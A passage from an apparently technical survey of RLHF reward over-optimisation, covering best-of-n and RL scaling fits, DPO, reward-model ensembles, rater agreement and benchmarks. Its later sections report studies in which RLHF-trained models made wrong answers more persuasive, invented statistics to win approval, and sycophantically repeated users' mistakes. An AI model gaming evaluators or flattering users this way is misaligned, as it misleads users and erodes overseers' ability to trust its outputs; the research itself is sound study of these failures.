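Best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4 and reinforcement learning at about 20. In the real experiments, reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score instead, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a reasonable measure of how far a single method has optimised, but a poor way to compare methods.

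*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) works out the largest reward gain any method could achieve for a given KL divergence. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO, DPO and GRPO (another reinforcement learning algorithm) fell well short.

### Larger reward models, more comparisons and early stopping

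Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and β changed smoothly enough to predict the peak for a given size. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size. If β in the example above fell from 0.2 to 0.15, the peak would move from a KL divergence of 20 to 106, and its height would rise from 0.90 to 1.55.

More comparisons also raised the gold score, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but going through the same ones four times didn't.

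Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one didn't over-optimise sooner. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger policy gained less from training because it started out better.

More surprisingly, the KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

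Stopping optimisation early avoids the decline in true reward but doesn't raise its peak. The proxy's score can't be used to decide when to stop, because it rises both before and after the peak. With real preferences, finding the peak requires new human judgements.

### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model is consistent, whereas people often disagree, but it can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues printed the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n at 10, it chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n at 100, it chose a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher and the gold model much lower, at −0.34. This is the over-optimisation that the gold model is meant to detect. But with n at 30,000, it chose a rambling answer about potholes, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge, at 0.55.

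The gold model and the proxies all used the GPT-3 design, so they may share errors like this one. If both overrate the same bad answer, choosing it looks like an improvement. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found evidence of this problem in reward models trained on human comparisons. They used one reward model to choose answers and others to score the chosen answers. The scores were higher from models built from the same pretrained model as the chooser than from models with a separate pretraining run.

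What people choose can also differ from what they want, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. An experiment that treats the labels as the truth can't measure that difference. For all these reasons, over-optimisation against a reward learned from people may start sooner than the gold-model curves suggest. Human judges' preference for the 2020 summaries also rose and then fell as optimisation increased, but we shouldn't expect the fitted coefficients to carry over.

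### The same hump without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint for each method and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

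Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the KL constraint was loose, models often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model declined most, while the largest declined hardly at all when trained with IPO. Correcting for length during training didn't remove the problem.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they are for either formula.

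Rafailov and colleagues think the cause may differ from that in ordinary RLHF. They point out that the comparisons leave much of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 4%. After training, the preferred answer has 2% and the rejected one 0.5%. The DPO loss has improved, because the preferred answer is now four times as likely as the other. But 5.5 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that nobody compared, and nothing in the loss ensures that those are any good. (Real answers have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.)

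A model trained with DPO also implies a reward for every answer, so the researchers could check how well that reward predicted people's choices. Among models of the same size, those whose rewards predicted choices better did not tend to write better summaries.

### A tiny average error can ruin the policy

The robot experiments had already produced reward models that predicted comparisons well but trained bad policies. An invented example shows how little error this takes. Half of a language model's answers are worth 0.4 and half are worth 0.6, except for one in 10,000, which is worth 0. The reward model gives these worthless answers a 1 and scores all the others correctly, so its mean squared error is 0.0001. The table shows the results of best-of-n sampling with this reward model.

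| n | Chance that a worthless answer is among the n | Average score from the reward model | Average true quality |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.2% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 50,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If a learned reward mistakenly gives its highest score to a rare, worthless answer, a search for the highest-scoring answer will select it whenever it appears. A thorough enough search is nearly certain to find it, even though testing the reward on ordinary answers would almost never reveal the fault.

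A KL penalty limits the damage only while it is strong. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty writes the worthless answer 1% of the time when the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, 37% of the time when β is 0.05, and 99% of the time when β is 0.03. The rate jumps abruptly because the policy's probabilities depend exponentially on reward divided by β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved more generally that the quality lost by training on a flawed reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with the inverse of the penalty's weight.

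Huang, Block and colleagues proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) that low average error can't rule out such failures in best-of-n. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's answers, with rewards between 0 and 1. For any small ε and almost any n, they constructed a case in which best-of-n falls short of a good policy by roughly √(n × ε²). In the table's example, that expression equals 0.04 when n = 16. When n = 10,000, it equals 1, which is the whole range of possible quality.

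Some guarantees return if the starting model already writes good answers often enough. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage number C, which is the average, over a good policy's answers, of how many times likelier that policy is to write them than the starting model. A policy that wrote only the 0.6 answers in the example would make each of them twice as likely, so C would be 2. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n then falls short of the good policy by at most

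C/n + √(n × ε²)

As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, while the second grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a badly misjudged one. Best-of-n is safe when n balances the two terms, but choosing that n requires knowing C and ε, which may vary by prompt.

The researchers' alternative replaces the exponential with a straight line. The new policy gives each answer a probability of

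π₀(y|x) × max(0, (r(x, y) − λ) / β)

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. No answer can become more than about 1/β times as likely as before, however highly the reward model scores it. With β at 0.01 in the example, this policy writes the worthless answer 0.4% of the time, whereas the ordinary KL-penalised policy writes practically nothing else. With a well-chosen β, the shortfall is at most about √(C × ε²), and it stays within that bound however many answers the method samples. No method can guarantee much better.

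Huang and colleagues tried both methods on school mathematics problems, using a reward model to choose among a language model's solutions. Accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while accuracy under their method rose and stayed high. But β must still be set to suit the reward model's error, which is unknown, and the guarantee has no value if that error is large or the starting model almost never writes a good answer.

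### Several reward models instead of one

If different reward models make different mistakes, disagreement between them can indicate an error. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

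Suppose the five models score one answer 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 4.8, and all score another 1.5. The first answer has the higher average, 1.8, only because one model gave it 4.8. Both cautious rules favour the second answer, because the first answer's lowest score is 0.9 and subtracting half the variance reduces its average to about 0.7.

The researchers used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and repeated the experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped, to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n with n up to 12,500, ensembles improved on a single reward model's final gold score by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation in either case, but plain averaging did over-optimise with noisy labels.

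Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it, but preventing it throughout training also took a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered quality considerably.

Training five reward models takes a lot of compute, but much of it may be unnecessary. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble in which three small output layers share one network. It reached about the same gold score under PPO as three separate reward models.

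Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human comparisons. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by running preference training five times from each of five pretraining runs. These models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when picking the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Ensembles that mixed pretraining runs beat those that varied only the preference training, and both beat single models.

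Even the most varied ensembles failed to correct some faults that all their members shared. Summarisers became too brief when the reward was for factual consistency and too wordy when it was for general quality. Assistants overused stock answer formats. All the reward models for a task were trained on the same comparisons, so they could all pick up the same misleading pattern.

The proof by Monteiro Paes and colleagues explains both sets of results. As an ensemble grows, training on it approaches training on the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero. Errors that all the members share don't average out. The success of Coste and colleagues may therefore be partly due to their gold model, since flipping labels at random adds the kind of error that averaging removes.

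### Fresh comparisons

New labels on the current policy's answers can correct an error that every reward model shares, provided that the labellers notice it. Online feedback did this in Atari, where agents trained on frozen reward models had collapsed. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit for language models. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of

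β × d × log k

In the illustration above, a single reinforcement learning run that reached d = 10 ended with a gain of only 0.39. Splitting it into four stages would add 2.77, for a total of about 3.2, more than three times the single run's peak.

That is a projection, and probably a generous one. It assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances can be summed. The researchers expect it to fail when the stages become very short, and they didn't test it. The best measured evidence involving people is Anthropic's controlled experiment that compared newer models' replies, which supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its size.

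### Measurements with a 70-billion-parameter judge

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one with newer and larger models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score.

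The peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With clean labels, this rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation between proxies. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, but linear and square-root growth fitted much worse. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

By this rule, the peak rises very slowly with more comparisons. Going from 600 to about 10,000 raises it as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000.

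Aouad and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. Suppose that the true qualities of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy with KL divergence K from its starting point, trained on M comparisons, can gain at most about

σ × √(2 × min(K, log M))

if the comparisons are all relevant to the prompt. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model can't raise this ceiling, though it can still lead the policy into the reward model's errors. A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons should therefore allow only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

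These experiments imitated KL-penalised reinforcement learning by reweighting answers from the starting model, without using human labels or training a new policy. The results followed the same rule. The researchers found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a developer working from human preferences doesn't have.

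## How far people agree, and how well reward models predict them

Developers who have no gold score have to judge a reward model by how well it predicts people's choices. But people often disagree about which of two answers is better, so even an excellent reward model will get some of their choices wrong.

### Agreement in the main datasets

Research teams usually report how often two raters pick the same answer from a pair, which would be half the time if they chose at random. The table covers the summary and assistant projects described earlier, along with *Safe RLHF* (2023), in which crowdworkers judged chat answers separately for helpfulness and safety. The last column estimates the highest rate at which a reward model could match a single rater's choices.

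| Task | Who agrees with whom | Agreement | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reddit summaries | Labellers with one another | 72% | 83% |
| Reddit summaries | Labellers with researchers | 73% | – |
| News summaries | Labellers with one another | 67% | 79% |
| InstructGPT | Labellers who produced the training data | 73% | 84% |
| InstructGPT | Held-out labellers | 77% | 87% |
| Anthropic's assistant | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% | – |
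| Safe RLHF, helpfulness | Crowdworkers with one another | 69% | 81% |
| Safe RLHF, safety | Crowdworkers with one another | 67% | 79% |
| Safe RLHF, one overall question | Crowdworkers with one another | 62% | 74% |

InstructGPT's held-out labellers took no screening test, yet they agreed with one another more often than the screened labellers did, so screening can't explain their high agreement rate. Bai and colleagues, who didn't select crowdworkers for agreement, reported one of the lowest rates.

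Agreement rates also depend on how hard the pairs are to judge. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. In the hardest pairs, both summaries came from the same RLHF model. If a model's answers become more alike as it improves, agreement can fall without the raters getting any worse.

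### What 73% agreement allows

Agreement of 73% doesn't mean that a reward model can be right at most 73% of the time. Suppose that each rater gives the majority answer with probability p. Two raters agree when both give that answer or neither does, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

and therefore

p = [1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)] / 2

For 73% agreement, p, the chance that a rater gives the majority answer, is about 0.84. A model that always gave the majority answer would match a single rater about 84% of the time. A second rater would match the first less often, because the second rater sometimes departs from the majority.

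This calculation assumes that raters answer independently and that all pairs are equally hard. If raters confer about a pair, they agree more often than they would if they judged it separately, and the formula overestimates p. Unequal difficulty also lowers the ceiling. In the extreme case, raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. They still agree 73% of the time, but no model can match a rater more often than that. With independent raters, the true ceiling is between 73% and 84%.

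One result from the summary project suggests it is nearer the top of that range. On pairs with enough labels, taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The equal-difficulty calculation predicts 78%, whereas voting would not have raised agreement if all the disagreement had come from pairs on which people chose at random. Stiennon and colleagues still collected only one label for most pairs so that they could cover more pairs.

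The ceiling applies to reward models that give an answer the same score for every person. If people have stable tastes, a model that takes the person's identity as an input could exceed the ceiling.

### Carelessness, unclear questions and different tastes

Raters may disagree because one was careless, because they understood the question differently, or because they want different things. Extra labels average out careless mistakes but can't remove differences in taste.

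Random labeling mistakes lower a reward model's accuracy only slightly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. When Wu reversed 30%, choosing the closest pairs, the reward models learned almost nothing useful, though reversing the same number of clear-cut pairs did much less harm. Real mistakes probably fall mostly on close pairs too, so random reversals may understate the damage they do.

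Some apparent disagreements are near-ties. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which trained experts and outside annotators could call two answers equally good. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group called a tie and the other didn't. If the annotators had been forced to choose, many of those pairs would have looked like disagreements about which answer was better.

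Agreement also depends on what people are asked to judge. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed less when they gave one overall verdict than when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. An overall verdict requires each person to decide how much helpfulness is worth giving up for safety, which the instructions may not specify.

The best evidence about taste comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had previously included only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The paper counted a pair as diverging if raters favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Raters had clear preferences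 on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and marked the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| How long or detailed the answer is | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
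| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Reasonable people can differ on most of these. But the researchers inferred the causes from the text, and they agreed only moderately with one another about them.

The Bradley–Terry formula can't distinguish a split in taste from a small difference in quality. If 60% of raters want a short answer and 40% want a long one, the formula gives the short answer a reward advantage of 0.41. If the starting model was equally likely to write either and β is 0.1, the best policy writes the short answer about 58 times as often as the long one, so the 40% who want a long answer almost never get one.

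Reward models often fail to distinguish pairs of answers that divide raters from pairs they agree on. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, a reward model trained on majority votes gave the answer it scored higher a 79% chance of winning on average. The average was about the same on pairs where raters' preferences diverged, and it was still 66% on pairs that most raters called a tie. Training on every individual vote lowered these probabilities overall but didn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer were better at identifying the pairs that divided raters.

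### Asking the same person twice

Having the same person judge a pair twice shows how much disagreement remains when differences in taste between people are removed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to each of several questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

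When people compared the same answers a second time, they preferred the same one 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for choices they had first called "much better" and 59% for "slightly better", though with so few people that gap could be due to chance. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, which makes people look less consistent than they would in a forced choice. Ignoring this, 68% self-agreement implies that one person's choices can be predicted at most about 80% of the time.

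In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of ratings from people in many countries, for raters who had scored the same answer more than once. One person gave a chatbot's routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers examined 44 such repeats and concluded that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference.

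Those cases can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers chose only cases with scores at least 15 points apart. A person's scores can also change without any change in preference. Someone who marks everything lower one day may still rank the answers in the same order, which is one reason to collect comparisons rather than scores.

In another dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues report that when two requests asked for the same thing in different words, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another. Only three pairs of requests were close enough in meaning for this test, so the rate may not hold for other questions.

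Dropping inconsistent raters can shift the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may be arithmetic, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

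Asking people to repeat their judgements also won't reveal a stable misunderstanding. A person who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will answer consistently, even if someone else takes it to mean "informative". Differences between countries in a dataset like PRISM could therefore come from how people read the question as well as from what they value.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured how often people who labelled techniques of social influence in text agreed with their own earlier labels and with each other's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.44 with themselves and about 0.32 with one another. If disagreement were all noise, the first figure would be no higher than the second, so some of their differences were evidently stable. However, labelling techniques isn't the same as stating a preference.

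Asking people to explain their choices may not reveal the cause either. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared pairs of AI answers and justified their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and 91% of the time they didn't object. They may have forgotten which answer they had picked, so the result doesn't show that their original choices were arbitrary. But they often wrote reasons for a choice they hadn't made, so such reasons are weak evidence of why people chose as they did.

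### What the 2020 reward model had learned

A reward model's overall accuracy doesn't show which qualities it rewards. To find out, Stiennon and colleagues tested their summary reward models on pairs containing a summary and an altered version of it. In some pairs, a labeller had made a small edit to improve the summary. In others, the researchers had swapped the roles of the people in it, so that the wrong person did or said something.

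| Test | 1.3-billion model | 6.7-billion model | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prefers the improved summary | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Prefers it when the edit made it shorter | – | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| Prefers the original to one with roles swapped | 92.9% | 97.2% | – |
| Agrees with labellers about news summaries | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |

The role-swap results show that the reward models had learned more than surface style, because a swapped summary contains nearly the same words as the original. The larger model recognized edits that improved a summary almost as well as people did, but it fell 14 points behind them when the edit also shortened the summary. This bias toward longer summaries barely affects the overall figure, but a policy trained on the reward model can exploit it in every summary it writes.

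On the news pairs, the larger model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would. A model could do better. If all the pairs were equally hard, one that always chose the majority answer would predict a labeller's choice with 79% accuracy.

Across reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones but were still worth including.

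OpenAI later tested whether a reward model could predict the choices of people it wasn't trained on. For InstructGPT, it split its labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth. The model predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices correctly, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. This drop is small, but it may be larger for people in general because OpenAI had selected all of these labellers with the same screening test.

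### RewardBench 2 and the policies that result

Developers can compare reward models on standard tests without hiring raters. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them from real conversations that earlier benchmarks hadn't used. In five of its six categories, a reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones for each prompt and passes if the good answer scores highest, so random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

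The sixth category, ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring "red" over "green". The table gives scores for three of the strongest models in the published results, which cover models up to 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general language model used as a judge.

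| Category | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion) | LMUnit (72 billion) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| Following precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 |

These scores mostly measure whether a reward model recognises correct answers, not whether it predicts which answers raters prefer. Malik and colleagues chose this design because preferences are subjective. A model that recognises correct answers well can still predict preferences poorly. Skywork-Reward-V2 models were also tested in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where they predicted users' strong preferences only 58.8% of the time on average. A simple model that weighed about a dozen features of the two answers, and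 was trained on other users' choices, reached 72.8%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a newer benchmark of how well reward models predict what suits a particular user, reports that the best model scored below 76% in every subject area.

A reward model's RewardBench 2 score is a good predictor of its performance in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87.

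Benchmark scores are a much poorer guide to how well a reward model will work in PPO. The researchers trained the same starting model with 17 different reward models. Very low scores went with weaker policies, but reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy because they came from a different base model than the policy did. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The researchers advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the reward model itself.

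Evidence from other benchmarks is mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites a finding from the RMB benchmark of only a weak link between accuracy on pairs and the quality of the resulting model.

A benchmark closer to the final task may better predict how well a reward model works in training. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) trained a search agent with each of two reward models. The one with the higher benchmark score raised the share of well-supported attempts from 19% to 40%. With the other, the share ended about ten points lower. Two reward models are too few to establish a pattern, and another AI model graded the attempts.

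### When raters agree but the formula is wrong

People can agree with each other, and a reward model can predict their choices accurately, even when the model rests on a mistaken assumption about what people are judging. In grid-world experiments, Knox and colleagues found that regret, the reward lost through poor actions, fitted people's choices between segments better than the reward summed over each segment did.

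If two clips of a game both earn no points but one ends right beside the goal, every rater might prefer that one, giving 100% agreement. To fit those choices, a reward model that sums rewards over each clip has to give points for approaching the goal, although the game gives none. Using more raters, or more careful ones, would only reinforce this error.

Researchers can replace summed reward with regret in the formula, but they must then estimate how much reward a perfect player could still get from each situation, which is difficult in a complicated task. This is less of a problem for language models because their reward models usually score a whole answer at once.

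Alternatively, they can train raters to fit the formula, for example by having them practise counting only what happens within a clip. Discussion can change how people judge. In the summary project, researchers agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of pairs, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% after discussing them. Training can reduce carelessness and settle what a question means, but it can also teach people to report the researchers' standard instead of their own, and raters who share a blind spot will agree on a wrong answer.

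## Tests where approval can be checked against the facts

Researchers look for mistakes that raters share by using questions with known answers. They ask people to judge a model's answers with limited time or information, as in ordinary labelling, and compare the judgements with the answer key.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and raters accept 40 of its right answers and 20 of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60%. The raters' error rate is 30%, because they rejected ten right answers and accepted 20 wrong ones. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, is 40%. Now suppose training changes only the number of wrong answers that raters accept, from 20 to 33. Approval rises to 73%, the error rate to 43% and the false positive rate to 66%, although the model is no more accurate.

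### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had decided which answer was correct. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, of which there were 34 on average.

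The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's untimed judgements of similar arguments, and a general one, trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers set the programming reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

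Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged answers from the models before and after training, without knowing which was which. There were 250 questions per task. Nobody saw the same question twice, and evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

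| Reward | Rise in approval (points) | Error rate before | Error rate after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more than half the time after training. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase.

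The evaluators also stated their confidence. After the model was trained, the readers marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence, while the programmers mostly did so with 75% confidence. The payment scheme discouraged people from choosing "unsure", so these figures aren't true probabilities. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the errors. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after training, so a few gullible people don't explain them either.

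The trained reading model made its wrong answers more persuasive. On a question about free access to academic journals, the original model gave a vague argument for the wrong choice, while the trained model supported the same choice with invented statistics. An evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. One program from the trained programming model passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. That model's wrong programs were also harder to read than the original model's, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions.

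Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the answer key as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and wrong answers misled people far less. On the reading task, the model had not been rewarded for arguing well, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This control suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading answers.

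The Chatbot Arena result is the most relevant to chat assistants, because its reward came from ordinary users' votes. The programming result shows the effect of a reward that imitates shallow checking, but no human judgements went into that reward directly. Training on approval doesn't always have this effect. For example, RLHF made the largest InstructGPT model far more truthful on questions about common misconceptions.

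### Errors behind a confident tone

People who have little time may judge an answer by its tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides either cautiously or authoritatively. The crowdworkers who judged the texts did not see these instructions. They marked the errors they noticed, and the researchers more carefully checked a sample of 300.

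The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive texts than in cautious ones. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without any instruction about tone, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious texts had more. The cautious texts had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

Hosking and colleagues had separate groups rate each text's assertiveness and its overall quality, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may not have caused the higher quality ratings, since a good answer can also sound more assured. But a reward model trained on such ratings could easily learn to reward an assertive tone. The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weak. At a given quality rating, a Llama 2 chat model sounded more assertive than the other models tested, but the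 models differed in much more than their use of RLHF.

### Agreeing with a user's mistake

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. For example, if a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

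To test whether human preferences encourage sycophancy, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply, which argued for the misconception, above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

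Crowdworkers chose between a sycophantic reply to a misconception and a correction with an explanation. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because they were judging someone else's mistake, the test measured whether a persuasive falsehood could fool them, not whether they enjoyed having their own views confirmed.

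These rates would probably be lower for ordinary answers, because the researchers had told a model to be sycophantic and used a reward model to pick the most convincing of 4,096 replies. In a related test on the hardest misconceptions, they generated 4,096 replies in the same way, and Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic one about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have picked one only about 25% of the time, when no truthful reply was available, so the reward model often chose a sycophantic reply over a truthful one.

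Sharma and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train a helpful assistant. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well they matched the user's beliefs, then fitted a logistic model to predict which reply people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. People also tended to prefer more truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

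During reinforcement learning on these preferences, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. But when the researchers used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often.

### How a small bias can grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation increases sycophancy. Because the ideal KL-penalised policy weights each answer by exp(r/β), agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when

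average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers

with both averages taken over the starting model's answers.

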